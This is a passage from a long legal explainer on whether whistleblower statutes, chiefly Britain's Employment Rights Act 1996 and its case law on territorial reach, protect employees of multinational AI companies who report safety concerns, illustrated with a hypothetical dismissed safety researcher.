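# Which country's whistleblower law protects staff of multinational AI companies

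## The questions to settle before any whistleblower law applies

Whistleblower laws are a branch of employment law that protects workers who report wrongdoing or danger at their organisation. If a worker's report meets the law's conditions, her employer may not punish her for it. If it does, she can ask a court or tribunal for a remedy, usually money and occasionally her job back. Each country writes its own rules, and US states and Canadian provinces write some too. But the companies that build the most capable AI models hire across borders. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are based in San Francisco and also hire in London, Tokyo and Seoul. If someone in one of those cities loses her job for reporting a problem with a model, she may be protected by local law, American law, both or neither.

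A protected disclosure is a report that meets a statute's conditions. Retaliation is dismissal or any other harm an employer does to a worker for making one. British law calls harm short of dismissal "detriment". Protection from such harm matters to workers like the AI employee quoted in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels. A worker's allegation does not usually have to be correct. Under the American state laws that the paper describes, she needs reasonable cause to believe it. The remedy is for how her employer treated her, so a tribunal that finds in her favour will not order the company to take an AI model off the market.

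### Five separate questions

Before any of this helps a worker in a multinational company, she needs a good answer to each of these:

1. Does the court or tribunal have jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear a claim against this particular defendant?
2. Which country's law governs the contract?
3. Does the whistleblower statute reach this worker, given where she lives and works?
4. Does the statute cover this kind of wrongdoing?
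5. Does the statute protect a report to this recipient?

People often confuse the questions of which court can hear a claim, which country's law governs the contract, and whether a statute applies, largely because lawyers use "jurisdiction" for both a court's power over a defendant and a statute's reach. A British appeal judge separated these questions in Simpson v Intralinks, a 2012 case about a software company. Employment Tribunals' *Judgment on Preliminary Hearing* (2025) in Margetson v Mishcon de Reya starts from that passage.

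Jurisdiction determines which court can hear a claim against which defendant, and a dispute about it can delay the merits for a long time. BetaKit's *“Stay tuned”: OpenAI teases Canadian office* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had argued an American court should hear a copyright suit brought by Canadian publishers, including the Globe and Mail and the Toronto Star. A dismissed worker faces the same problem when she wants to sue the American parent as well as her local employer. She must also find the right forum within a country. In Britain, she must bring statutory employment claims in an employment tribunal, while an ordinary claim for breach of contract normally belongs in the civil courts.

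An employment contract's governing law, which the employer and worker can usually choose, determines their rights and duties under the contract, such as notice, bonuses and confidentiality. They have much less say over a statute's territorial reach, which is where workers and events must be located for the legislature to have meant the statute to cover them. A clause choosing English law does not by itself bring a person in another country under British employment legislation.

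What the worker reported is a separate matter from where she sat when she reported it. Wilson and colleagues give two American examples, as the law stood in June 2025: California protected reports of illegal acts, while New York also protected reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety. An engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful product might therefore have a claim under one state's law and none under the other's. (The British statute's term for the wrongdoing or danger that a disclosure is about is the "relevant failure".)

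This question is especially difficult for AI staff because much of what worries them may break no law. In June 2025, Wilson and colleagues could identify no American law that specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. They describe a July 2024 complaint in which OpenAI employees relied on securities law instead. The employees argued that the company had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. This argument would not work against a company that had made no such commitments, however risky its models were.

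Protection also depends on who receives the report. Wilson and colleagues sort recipients into the employer, government bodies such as a regulator, and everyone else, including the press. Statutes commonly set stricter conditions for reports to the last group. British law also lets workers report to certain named bodies, called prescribed persons, on easier terms than to other outsiders. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a worker who gives trade secrets to a lawyer or a government official, or who files them under seal in court, but not one who gives them to a journalist. One respondent to the survey that Wilson and colleagues cite thought that going anonymously to journalists, which can be the least protected route, might be the most effective course for urgent concerns. Another had not known of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality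 agreement.

A claim can pass four of these five tests and still fail. Suppose an engineer lives and works in Singapore for a London company, under a contract governed by English law, and tells her manager that the company is committing fraud. A London tribunal has jurisdiction over the company. The British statute, the Employment Rights Act 1996, covers reports of crimes such as fraud, and its conditions are easiest to meet when a worker reports to the employer. She will probably still lose, because the Act ordinarily does not cover people who both live and work abroad. In Margetson, a solicitor in Singapore brought a claim against his London firm and lost for this reason alone, and the tribunal never decided whether his disclosures qualified.

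### How American AI companies employ people abroad

Several of the answers depend on who the legal employer is. For staff outside the United States, it is often a different company from the one whose brand they work under.

American AI companies usually operate in London through a subsidiary, a legally separate company that the parent owns. Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)* lists a private company incorporated in January 2023 with an office on Cheapside. Its parent is Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware corporation with its main office in San Francisco, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares. A researcher whose contract is with the British company has no employment contract with the American one, even if her manager, projects and shares all come from there. The British company's 2024 accounts include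 its own pension and social security costs, and City AM's *Anthropic* calculated total staff costs of almost £560,000 per UK employee, which is consistent with the company employing its own staff.

OpenAI has a similar structure. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports from the accounts that its British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and charged the parent for the research and development it carried out. Share-based pay made up £168 million of the £258 million in staff costs, or about two thirds, which becomes important when an employee is dismissed.

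A parent can also employ people abroad directly rather than through a local company. This makes it simpler for a worker to sue the parent, because the parent is her employer. Secondment is a temporary posting to another company or country while the original employment continues, so people working in the same office can have different employers. A San Francisco engineer who spends six months in the London office may remain an employee of the American parent, and a London researcher who travels abroad for a training run may remain an employee of the British subsidiary.

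"Remote" describes only where someone works. A remote worker's contract might be with a subsidiary, with the parent company, or with an outside firm that employs people locally on a client's behalf. Job advertisements often don't specify which, so the contract is the document to read.

The largest published staff numbers are for Britain. Anthropic had more than 200 staff in London in April 2026 and planned an office for up to 800, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). About 60 of the London staff were AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reported that OpenAI had about 200 people in the city that month, across research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, and expected to open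 a permanent office for 544 in 2027. Bowden's *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London* (2026) put the research team at 30 in February. Growth alone may explain the difference between the subsidiary's average of 110 staff in 2025 and OpenAI's 200 people in April 2026. The figures don't show whether all 200 have contracts with the subsidiary.

Google DeepMind is much bigger, with around 2,000 people in the UK according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, an article on the same February announcement. It also differs in that its London staff, though they work for an American group, are at the company's head office. DeepMind started as a British company, and Google bought it in 2014.

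SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 26 September 2025 that Anthropic planned to open its first Asia-Pacific office in Tokyo, and Anthropic announced the opening later that autumn. The Seoul office followed on 17 June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) described it as open and hiring. Neither announcement gives a headcount. By September 2026 the company also had offices in Bengaluru and Sydney and was planning a fifth in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic to set up fifth APAC office in Singapore* (2026). OpenAI's careers page lists vacancies in both Tokyo and Seoul, including sales managers and engineers who help customers use the models. These vacancies don't show how many people work there, but they suggest that a whistleblower in either city could easily be someone who saw a model go wrong at a customer's site rather than someone who helped train it.

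In Toronto the clearest example is a smaller laboratory, Boson AI, a Silicon Valley company that works on voice AI. Its Toronto office is growing faster than its headquarters, Nichols (2026) reported in November in *Why Boson AI’s Toronto office is growing faster than its Silicon Valley*. BetaKit's *ElevenLabs to open Toronto office and double Canadian headcount* reports that ElevenLabs, a voice software company based in New York, had 13 people in Canada in July 2026, some of them in Toronto, and planned to open an office in the city and double its Canadian staff by the end of the year. OpenAI advertises jobs there as "Ontario - Remote", including one for a support engineer and one for a cyber operations strategist on a trust and safety team that deals with critical harms, who might well have something to report.

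### A dismissed safety researcher

Suppose a safety researcher lives in London and works there for the British subsidiary of an American AI company. Her salary is £150,000, and she has £400,000 of unvested shares in the US parent, which become fully hers only if she stays for a set time. The parent trained a model in the United States and released it after it failed the company's own safety tests. She reports this, and the subsidiary dismisses her.

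These sums are modest for the industry. By Ingham's figures, the average salary at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025 was roughly £794,000. But the proportions are realistic, and most of what she stands to lose is promised by a company on another continent, under a share agreement separate from her employment contract. How easily she can value it depends on the company. Anthropic's shares began trading in New York in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s record IPO sets up a windfall for Canadian pension funds* (McIntyre, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not go public in 2026, so its staff have no stock exchange price to use.

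She starts from a fairly strong position on the questions about place. A British tribunal can hear a claim against a British subsidiary, and the British statute typically covers people who live and work in London. Her contract with the subsidiary very likely specifies English law, though the share agreement may well specify American law. Whether she reported legal wrongdoing is a harder question. Training, testing and release all happened in the United States, and a company that ignores its own safety tests has not necessarily broken any law there or in Britain. Her position also depends on whom she told. If she told her manager, she is in a different position from a colleague who sent the same test results to an American official or a newspaper.

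The answers depend on where the researcher works. If she worked in Toronto, Tokyo or Seoul, a different statute would apply to the same facts about the model. The law differs even within the United Kingdom. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects whistleblowers in Great Britain (England, Wales and Scotland), while Northern Ireland has the Employment Rights (Northern Ireland) Order 1996. "British law" here means the law of Great Britain, so it doesn't cover a researcher in Belfast.

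How the courts would treat an AI company's employee is partly guesswork, because the case law comes from other industries. The Employment Tribunals judgment of 2025 reviews decisions on territorial reach that concerned, among others, an oil services company, a law firm and teachers whom the British government employed in European schools, but no AI company. Employment tribunals decide a great many cases, so one involving an AI company may have gone largely unnoticed, but the leading authorities do not include one. Applying these authorities to AI staff looks fairly safe where a rule depends on where someone lives and works, because that is no different for a safety researcher than for a solicitor. It is less safe where a rule depends on where the wrongdoing happened, because a company may train a model and decide to release it in one country while its users are everywhere.

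## Deciding whether British law covers the worker

The London researcher's employer is unlikely to dispute that the Employment Rights Act 1996 covers her. Disputes arise when a worker's home, workplace or employer is less clearly British. For example, she might spend two weeks of every month in San Francisco, have moved to Lisbon and kept the same job, or have accepted a posting to Tokyo shortly before she reported the failed safety tests. The Act contains no rule for these cases, so judges have had to make one, which a London tribunal was still applying in August 2025.

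### The rule that Parliament repealed

Section 196 of the Act used to bar employees from claiming unfair dismissal if they "ordinarily" worked outside Great Britain, as Thompsons Solicitors' *Working abroad* explains. Courts found this rule hard to interpret, and Parliament repealed it in 1999 without replacing it. Lord Hoffmann was the judge who later had to deal with the result.

The remaining provision, a short sentence in section 94(1), gives an employee the right not to be unfairly dismissed. Read literally, it protects every employee in the world. The parties to the first leading case agreed that it could not mean that, but nothing in the statute's wording showed where the limit lay. A tribunal therefore has to decide what Parliament must have intended. It has no discretion to allow a deserving claim if the Act does not apply to the job.

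Most of the people in the leading cases were not whistleblowers, but tribunals apply the same territorial limit to whistleblowers because everyone who claims unfair dismissal relies on the same general right, in section 94(1). If a researcher is dismissed and the main reason is a protected disclosure, such as a safety report, section 103A makes the dismissal automatically unfair, but she still claims under that general right. Tribunals also apply the limit to whistleblowers' claims for detriment, although a claim against a colleague abroad can raise a further dispute about whether the Act covers the colleague, as Lewis Silkin's *Court of Appeal rules on liability of overseas co-workers for whistleblowing* explains.

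### A security supervisor, a youth worker and a pilot

The starting point is Lawson v Serco (2006), in which the House of Lords, then the highest court, heard three appeals together. Mr Lawson supervised security at a Royal Air Force base on Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, for the British company Serco. Mr Botham was a youth worker at British military sites in Germany and counted as a UK resident for tax. Mr Crofts was a pilot for Cathay Pacific, the Hong Kong airline, employed through a subsidiary, but he lived in Britain and was permanently based at Heathrow. The Court of Appeal had let only Mr Crofts's claim go ahead because the other two men did all their work abroad, according to Old Square Chambers' *Lawson v. Serco, Botham v. Ministry of Defence, Crofts v. Veta* (2006), but the Lords let all three claims proceed.

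Lord Hoffmann, whose speech the other judges adopted, classified employees as standard, travelling or expatriate. The Act covers the standard employee, who is working in Great Britain when she loses her job.

A travelling ("peripatetic") employee works in several countries, so a tribunal treats the place where she is based as her place of work. Mr Crofts flew all over the world but was based in London. British law covered him even though his employer and the airline behind it were both foreign, which is encouraging for staff of American companies. An engineer who lives and works in London under a contract with the San Francisco parent should be protected too. A foreign employer is mostly a problem when the work is also abroad.

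The expatriate both works and is based abroad, so the Act normally does not cover her. It makes little difference if she is British, has a British employer or was recruited in London. In *Serco Ltd v Lawson; Botham v Ministry of Defence* (2006), Lord Hoffmann could think of two exceptions. The first was for people working in what amounts to a British enclave in a foreign country, such as a military base, and it covered Mr Lawson and Mr Botham. The second was for an employee whom a British employer posts abroad for the purposes of a business carried on in Britain, such as a newspaper's foreign correspondent. He contrasted the correspondent with someone who works for a foreign business that has British owners, or for the foreign branch of a British business. A safety researcher in Tokyo could therefore be covered or not, depending on whether she works there for a business carried on in Britain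 or for a foreign business or branch.

He also approved an earlier decision against Mrs Bryant, a British national whom the British embassy in Rome had hired locally. If even a job at a British embassy does not bring a British citizen within the Act, a job at an AI company's overseas office won't either, even if the company has a London subsidiary.

### From categories to a test of connection

Some workers did not fit Lord Hoffmann's examples. In the UK Supreme Court's *Duncombe and others v Secretary of State for Children, Schools and Families* (2011), the claimants were teachers whom the British government employed in European Schools abroad. They were not representing a business in Britain, and the schools were international enclaves rather than British ones because they exist mainly for the children of European officials. Lady Hale said it was a mistake to "torture" the facts of a job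 to make them match one of the examples. The examples illustrated the principle that the job must be tied to Great Britain and its employment law much more strongly than to any other legal system.

The teachers succeeded on a combination of four facts that few AI researchers will ever be able to show. Their employer was the British government, which cannot be based anywhere else. English law governed their contracts. They worked in enclaves with no particular connection to the host country, and paid no local tax. Finally, it would have been odd to protect a teacher at the European School in England but not colleagues doing the same job elsewhere.

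The UK Supreme Court's *Ravat v Halliburton Manufacturing and Services Ltd* (2012) is much closer to their situation. Ismail Ravat was an accounts manager who lived in Preston, England. His employer was a British company near Aberdeen, one of about 70 subsidiaries and associates of an American oil services corporation. He alternated between 28 days working in Libya and 28 days at home, when a colleague did the job. The work was for a German company in the same group, and the British company charged it for his services. A manager in Cairo, employed by a third company in the group, decided to make him redundant.

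The court held that the Act covered him, although on paper he was working in Africa for a German business and a man in Egypt dismissed him. His employer kept him on British pay and pension terms, paid him in sterling, deducted British tax and paid for his commute. When he asked in 2003 whether British employment law would still protect him in Libya, his manager assured him that it would. Human resources staff in Aberdeen guided the dismissal, and the redundancy consultation, grievance hearing and appeal all took place there.

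Lord Hope restated the test as whether the claim's connection with Great Britain and British employment law was strong enough that Parliament would have thought it appropriate for a tribunal to hear it. The place of work normally decides whether British law applies. Someone who both lives and works abroad needs an especially strong connection to be covered, but Mr Ravat could rely on a weaker one because his home was in Britain.

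He also gave little weight to the work being for the German company. The companies a multinational chooses to operate through, he wrote, "may deflect attention from the reality of the situation" in which an employee finds himself. OpenAI's British subsidiary charges its American parent for research, much as Halliburton's British company charged the German one, so a lawyer for the company might argue that a London employee is really working for a business in San Francisco. After Ravat, that argument should not succeed on its own when the employee lives in Britain.

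Mr Ravat lost his job in May 2006, however, and it took him almost six years to establish that the Act covered him. A tribunal found that it did, an appeal tribunal disagreed, the Scottish appeal court reversed that decision by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court settled the question in his favour in February 2012. The case still had to go back for a decision on whether his dismissal had been unfair.

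### Working partly in Britain

Later in 2012 the Court of Appeal applied the easier standard to a whistleblower. Ms Bates van Winkelhof, an English solicitor and member of the London law firm Clyde & Co, worked mainly in Tanzania with a local firm. According to the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Bates van Winkelhof v Clyde & Co & Anor*, she told Clyde & Co's money laundering officers in November 2010 that the local firm's managing partner had admitted to her that he paid bribes, an allegation Clyde & Co denied. The Tanzanian firm dismissed her within two days, and Clyde & Co expelled her in January 2011.

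She had spent 78 days working in London in an 11-month period. Clyde & Co argued that the tribunal should have weighed her connections with Britain against her connections with Tanzania. Lord Justice Elias replied that a tribunal needs that comparison when someone works wholly abroad, because the foreign country then has a strong claim to supply the law. For someone who lives or works in Britain for part of the time, the tribunal need only find that the British connection is strong enough in itself. Hers was. (Whether a member of a law firm counted as a "worker" at all was a separate dispute, which went to the Supreme Court.)

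A worker who spends a quarter of her time in London is not necessarily protected, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Fuller v United Healthcare Services Inc* (2014) shows. Mr Fuller was an American executive with a home in Texas and a contract with a company headquartered in Minnesota. In January 2012 he began an assignment that required him to spend about 49% of his time in Britain, where he was to be managing director of the group's British subsidiary. The company rented a flat for him in London and charged his salary to the British business. He later claimed that it had dismissed him for making protected disclosures.

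He lost, although he spent more of the year in Britain than Ms Bates van Winkelhof had. The employment judge accepted that ordinarily working in Britain at the time of dismissal was the strongest possible sign that the Act applied, but did not treat it as conclusive. The worker's contract gave the United States as his base. He kept his home there, was paid in dollars, and kept his American pension, bonus and public holidays. The judge saw the London work as a continuation of his old job with a different emphasis. The company had also ended the assignment and recalled him to the United States before it ended his employment.

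On appeal, his lawyer argued that this result would strip protection from people sent from abroad to work beside British colleagues. The appeal judge dismissed the appeal because the employment judge had made no error of law. That does not mean that every tribunal would have decided the same way. An earlier appeal judge had thought it arguably surprising that a 49% presence might not be enough for British equality law to apply.

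A Californian engineer on secondment to London seems much more likely to be covered by British law if she moves there than if she flies in and out, even if she is on the parent company's payroll either way. Oppenheim's *The territorial scope of English employment rights* describes the case of Mr Pervez, a bond trader who lived in Hong Kong and worked there for a local company in the Macquarie banking group. The group sent him to London in 2008 for a year, with an option to extend the assignment to five. Although the Hong Kong company remained his employer, the appeal tribunal held in 2010 that the British statutes covered his unfair dismissal and discrimination claims. The judge in Fuller distinguished that case partly because Mr Fuller had kept his home in Texas.

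### Living and working abroad

British law rarely covers workers who have left Britain altogether. The Dhunna case is useful for AI staff because it also involved the British subsidiary of an American company. Mr Dhunna sold financial research for CreditSights in London. When the American holding company opened an office in Dubai, he moved there and passed his clients to colleagues in Britain, according to RWK Goodman's *Territorial jurisdiction test does not require comparison* (2014). The Dubai office eventually closed and he lost his job. He lost his claim even though his employer was British and he had worked in London for years.

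His lawyers argued that the tribunal should compare the merits of the two countries' employment laws. The Court of Appeal rejected this in 2014, reasoning that Parliament could not have meant British law to apply wherever the local law was less generous to employees. This rule is harsh for a whistleblower who moves to a country with no whistleblower statute, because the lack of local protection does not help her get British protection.

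In 2018 the Court of Appeal heard two more expatriates' cases together and decided them differently. Mr Jeffery worked in Bangladesh for the British Council, which promotes British culture. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Jeffery v The British Council* (2016) described him as "truly expatriate" but held that the Act covered him, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Devereux Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on territoriality* (2018) explains that the first tribunal had failed to weigh his Civil Service pension, an adjustment to his pay for tax, and his employer's status as a public body.

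Mr Green lived in Lebanon and worked in Saudi Arabia for SIG Trading, a British company. The tribunal found that the Saudi business was distinct from the rest of SIG's business, so he did not resemble the newspaper correspondent, and his claim failed. The judges in the two cases disagreed about how far the question is one of fact, but they agreed that an appeal should succeed only if the tribunal considered the wrong things, left out something relevant or reached a wrong assessment. Mr Jeffery won largely because his tribunal had overlooked three useful facts. Since the grounds for appeal are limited, a worker needs to give the first tribunal every useful fact.

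Nearly all the expatriates who succeeded in these cases had some tie to the British state. Mr Lawson guarded a British air base, Mr Botham worked for the Ministry of Defence, the teachers worked for the government and Mr Jeffery worked for a public body. Even such a tie is not enough for someone hired locally. *Territorial scope, again* (Buxton, 2020) discusses a consular officer who lost. The officer lived in Cairo, was recruited there by the British embassy and paid Egyptian tax. An AI company's employee abroad has no tie to the state, and will have to rely on other facts about her job.

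In the Employment Tribunal case *Margetson v Mishcon de Reya LLP* (2025), Mr Margetson, the Singapore solicitor, listed 34 facts that connected him or his job with Britain. They included his English qualification, his London firm, a contract under English law, and budgets that needed approval in London. The judge still called it "a very clear case" against him.

He reasoned that most of the 34 followed from the undisputed facts that Mr Margetson was British and had joined a London firm, and that a claimant cannot strengthen a case by restating the same fact. But Mr Margetson was settled in Singapore with his family, paid tax there on his earnings, answered to a manager in the same office, and had worked in London for 11 days in four years.

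Several of Mr Margetson's points had helped Ms Bates van Winkelhof. The judge in her case gave weight to the London time-recording system, invoices generated in Britain, administrative support from London and her listing as a member of the firm. In Mr Margetson's case, the same sort of evidence counted for almost nothing. The obvious difference is that she regularly worked in London and he did not, so her evidence only had to show a sufficient connection with Britain, while his had to outweigh his connection with Singapore. AI staff abroad can expect shared software, company-wide training and a London manager who signs off their projects to count for just as little.

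It is unclear exactly how much British work moves someone from the harder standard to the easier one, but the change comes somewhere between 11 days in four years and 78 days in 11 months. Mr Margetson conceded that he worked wholly outside Britain. The judge, who had first wondered whether the concession was right, described the dividing line as a matter of "assessment and common sense". The decision in Mr Margetson's case is first-level, so other tribunals need not follow it, though the judge applied the higher courts' rulings in a conventional way.

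One expatriate succeeded in a case unconnected to the state, *Lodge v Dignity & Choice in Dying & Anor*. She had moved to Australia and kept doing her job remotely for an organisation in London. An employment tribunal awarded her £6,142.15 for breach of contract but refused to hear her claims for unfair dismissal and whistleblowing detriment. The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that she could bring those claims too. This is probably the most useful precedent for a remote AI worker, because her work remained part of a London operation even though she did it from Australia.

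### What a choice of English law is worth

A contract governed by English law does not by itself give a worker British whistleblower protection, although employers often use such contracts and workers understandably assume that the protection comes with them. Under section 204 of the Act, it does not matter for the purposes of the Act whether the law that otherwise governs a person's employment is UK law. For the same reason, the London researcher would not lose the Act's protection because her contract specified Californian law.

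An employer and a worker cannot create protection by agreement either. In the 2018 appeals, Lord Justice Underhill wrote that an employee "cannot contract into the protection of the 1996 Act". If choosing English law in the contract were enough, a British company could extend the whole Act to staff abroad by using its standard contract, and the exception for some expatriates would replace the general rule that the Act does not cover people working abroad.

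A contract's choice of English law can still help show that British law covers the worker. In Duncombe, Lady Hale relied on the teachers' English-law contracts because they affected what protection each side expected. SIG's lawyers argued that the Court of Appeal should ignore that part of her reasoning because nobody had shown her section 204. Lord Justice Underhill accepted that the question was not straightforward, but concluded that his court could not disregard a Supreme Court ruling, and that a choice of law could in any case be relevant to a statute's reach without deciding it.

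Littleton Chambers' *Ed Kemp and Grahame Anderson in important Court of Appeal case* reports that a tribunal may give more weight to a choice-of-law clause that the parties specifically negotiated than to one from a standard contract. Mr Green's clause was standard, according to ICLR's *Green v SIG Trading Ltd* (2017), because SIG had used its ordinary British terms. Mr Margetson's was also unremarkable, because a London partnership would be expected to use English law wherever its new partner worked.

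An employer's assurance that British employment law will continue to apply cannot bind a tribunal, but the Supreme Court treated one as relevant in Mr Ravat's case, especially because the company then acted in line with it. A researcher leaving for Tokyo would benefit from getting such an assurance in writing and finding out which office would handle a grievance or dismissal.

### The argument that whistleblowing deserves a wider reach

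So far whistleblowers have had to meet the same test as everyone else. Several have argued that they shouldn't have to, because whistleblower law, unlike ordinary employment law, protects the public as well as the employee, and the public may be in Britain even when the employee is not.

In *Smania v Standard Chartered Bank* (2014), the Employment Appeal Tribunal considered the case of Mr Smania, an Italian who lived in Singapore and worked there under a Singaporean contract. He lost his job at the British bank after alleging financial malpractice in its Singapore branch. His only link with Britain was the bank's head office. His lawyers accepted that he could not pass the ordinary test, but argued that Parliament must have intended a looser one for whistleblowers. They said that whistleblowing is a form of free expression, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects,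 and that free expression includes the right of listeners to receive information. People in Britain, they argued, had an interest in hearing about misconduct at a British bank.

They also relied on Bleuse, a case in which the appeal tribunal had extended British holiday pay rules to a man working in mainland Europe because he could not otherwise have enforced a right under European Union law.

Mr Justice Langstaff rejected all of this. Bleuse was about a directly effective European right, and neither European Union law nor the Convention applied in Singapore. Section 103A only made it easier to show that a dismissal was unfair, and did not create a separate right for whistleblowers. Section 196 was still in force when Parliament added the whistleblowing provisions in July 1999, so at first they did not apply abroad. He was also troubled that, if Mr Smania was right, anyone of any nationality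 in any country could bring a whistleblowing claim in Britain as long as the employer had a base in the United Kingdom.

The history is less decisive than it looks, because Parliament repealed section 196 a few months later for everyone, including whistleblowers, and the Supreme Court in Ravat treated the old constraints as gone. Still, the history suggests that Parliament gave no special thought to whistleblowers abroad, so it is hard to find any intention to favour them.

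Mr Fuller had made a shorter version of the argument, based on the public interest in encouraging disclosures. The employment judge thought it logical and desirable to treat all dismissals consistently. In 2015 the Employment Appeal Tribunal followed *Fuller* and *Smania* in *Strickland v Kier Ltd & Ors* and again rejected a wider test.

In the Court of Appeal, Mr Green's lawyers argued that Article 10 of the Convention, which protects free expression, should apply whenever an employer carries out or decides on the retaliation in Britain, wherever the employee works. Lord Justice Underhill rejected this rule because it would make the United Kingdom responsible even where the connection with Britain was far too accidental. His example was a Japanese employee of a Japanese company, working in Japan, whose manager rebukes him for a disclosure during a one-day business trip to London. He also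 rejected a narrower version of the argument, because he thought the Convention should require the same link with Britain that Lawson and Ravat already require.

This closes off what might have been an AI whistleblower's best argument. A dangerous model released in California can harm people in Manchester within the hour, and they have the same interest in hearing about it whether the engineer who found the problem was sitting in London or Singapore. British courts have considered that kind of reasoning and turned it down. No one has yet put it to them in an AI case, but it would probably take the Supreme Court or Parliament to change the result. (Where the wrongdoing itself took place is a separate matter, under section 43B(2).)

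### Applying the test to the researcher

In the simplest versions of the running example, the researcher's home and base decide whether British law covers her. If she splits her time 60/40 between London and San Francisco but lives in London and has a contract with the British subsidiary, a tribunal could treat her as a travelling employee with a London base, like the pilot, or as someone who works partly in Britain. British law should cover her on either view. A Californian colleague who visits Britain for half the year looks much more like Mr Fuller.

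The researcher's case is harder if she works in Lisbon. If she never comes back to Britain, she needs an especially strong connection to it, and the result may depend on which business her work belongs to. She will say that she is still part of the London safety team, as Mrs Lodge was still part of a London organisation. The company may reply that San Francisco directs and pays for the research, and that she chose to move to Portugal for her own reasons, as Mr Dhunna chose Dubai. She can use Ravat to answer the first point, though Mr Ravat had the advantage of living in Britain. Regular working weeks in London would help her a good deal, because she could then argue for the easier standard.

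Lord Justice Underhill and Buxton disagree about how a tribunal should approach the case of the employee who goes to Tokyo. Lord Justice Underhill thought that tribunals should stop using labels such as the exception for people posted abroad by a British business, and should weigh the connections in every case. Buxton argues that Lord Hoffmann's two exceptions are still good law and can decide a suitable case by themselves. If Buxton is right, a researcher who goes to Tokyo for six months to run safety tests for the London team can rely solely on her similarity to the newspaper correspondent. Tribunals will probably follow Lord Justice Underhill, whose view the appeal tribunal adopted in the Cairo embassy case, but she has a good claim under either approach. Her claim would be poor if she transferred to a Japanese subsidiary. Mr Margetson worked for a branch of his London firm, and the judge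 said that his task would have been harder still if he had worked for a truly independent overseas company.

British protection would not necessarily replace local protection. Fraser notes that the mandatory rules of the country where an employer posts someone can apply regardless of the contract's terms.

The results below assume that the company has a British subsidiary. They are inferences, and quite small differences in the facts could change the last four.

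| Version of the example | Likely result under the 1996 Act | Facts that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Full time in London | Covered | She lives and works in Britain when she loses her job. The parent's nationality and an American-law share agreement do not change this. |
| 60% London, 40% San Francisco | Very probably covered | Her home and base are in London, and the British subsidiary employs her. An American home and contract would make this much less certain. |
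| Californian visiting London for half the year | Probably not covered | She keeps her home, contract, pay and benefits in the United States, as Mr Fuller did. Moving to London for the assignment would improve her position. |
| London hire working remotely from Lisbon | Uncertain, with a reasonable case if she still works for the London team | The British subsidiary still employs and manages her, and her work is part of its business. Regular work in London helps. A permanent move to a role run from San Francisco hurts. |
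| London employee on a temporary posting to Tokyo | Probably covered | She keeps her British employer, pay and pension, does the London team's work and has a date to return. |
| London employee who transfers permanently to the Tokyo office | Probably not covered | She lives in Japan, works for the Japanese business under local management and pays tax there. Having started her career in London is not enough. |

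## Whether wrongdoing abroad counts under British law

The London researcher's company trained, tested and released its model in the United States. Her report can still be a protected disclosure under section 43B(2) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, because the relevant failure can happen in any country and be governed by any country's law. In June 2024, section 43B listed six kinds of relevant failure: crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, dangers to health or safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these.

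The rule allows wrongdoing abroad to count, but it does not protect any additional workers. Mr Smania alleged malpractice in Singapore, which could count as a relevant failure, but he lost because he also worked there. If the researcher and a colleague in San Francisco send the same test results to the same manager, only the researcher can bring a British claim.

Tribunals have accepted reports about foreign wrongdoing without much difficulty. In *International Petroleum Limited v Osipov* (2017), the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld findings in favour of the chief executive of an Australian oil company, who had reported problems with the company's business in Niger. In *Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate Management Limited* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal considered the case of a London underwriter who suspected an Italian company of making a fraudulent insurance claim over a well in Vietnam.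 The first tribunal had accepted that his early reports were protected.

Whatever kind of failure she reports, the researcher must disclose information that a tribunal can assess, such as "the model failed this test in March and we released it in April". "This company doesn't care about safety" is too vague. She must also reasonably believe, given her knowledge and position, that the facts tend to show a relevant failure.

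### A crime under another country's law

The leading case on mistakes about the law is the Court of Appeal's *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Mr Babula, an American, taught at a British college. Students told him that their previous lecturer had said he wished for a September 11 attack in London. Mr Babula believed the lecturer had incited racial hatred, and he contacted the CIA and FBI. The tribunal chairman decided the lecturer had at worst incited religious hatred, which was not a crime at the time. He therefore ruled against Mr Babula, following *Kraus v Penna*, an earlier appeal decision that a worker cannot rely on a legal obligation that does not exist.

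The Court of Appeal rejected that approach. In a passage quoted by the legal commentary site Mondaq, Lord Justice Wall held that a belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong, and even if the facts the worker believes in would not amount to a crime. He did not think that workers in factories, shops and offices should need detailed knowledge of criminal law.

This reasoning should help whistleblowers even more when the law is foreign, although that is an inference. A researcher in London has less reason to know American criminal law than Mr Babula had to know the British law on racial hatred. Suppose she reports her belief that the parent company committed fraud by telling investors the model had passed its tests. Her report could qualify even if American prosecutors would need to prove something she had not considered.

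A tribunal would allow her less room for error on the facts, particularly if she ran the tests herself. An earlier appeal decision quoted in Babula held that a worker's belief in her factual claims matters more when she claims direct knowledge of them. She can be wrong about American fraud law and still be protected, but she will struggle if she reports a failed test that she knows the model passed. A company lawyer who made the same mistake about fraud law would probably find it harder to persuade a tribunal that the mistake was reasonable.

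### A legal obligation rather than a safety policy

A worker can also report that someone has failed to comply with a legal obligation, or is likely to, and the obligation can come from a foreign statute. Mr Osipov had warned that his company's data room, where potential buyers could examine its records, contained another oil company's data without permission. He said this breached the Niger Petroleum Code. The appeal judge accepted the Code as the source of the obligation.

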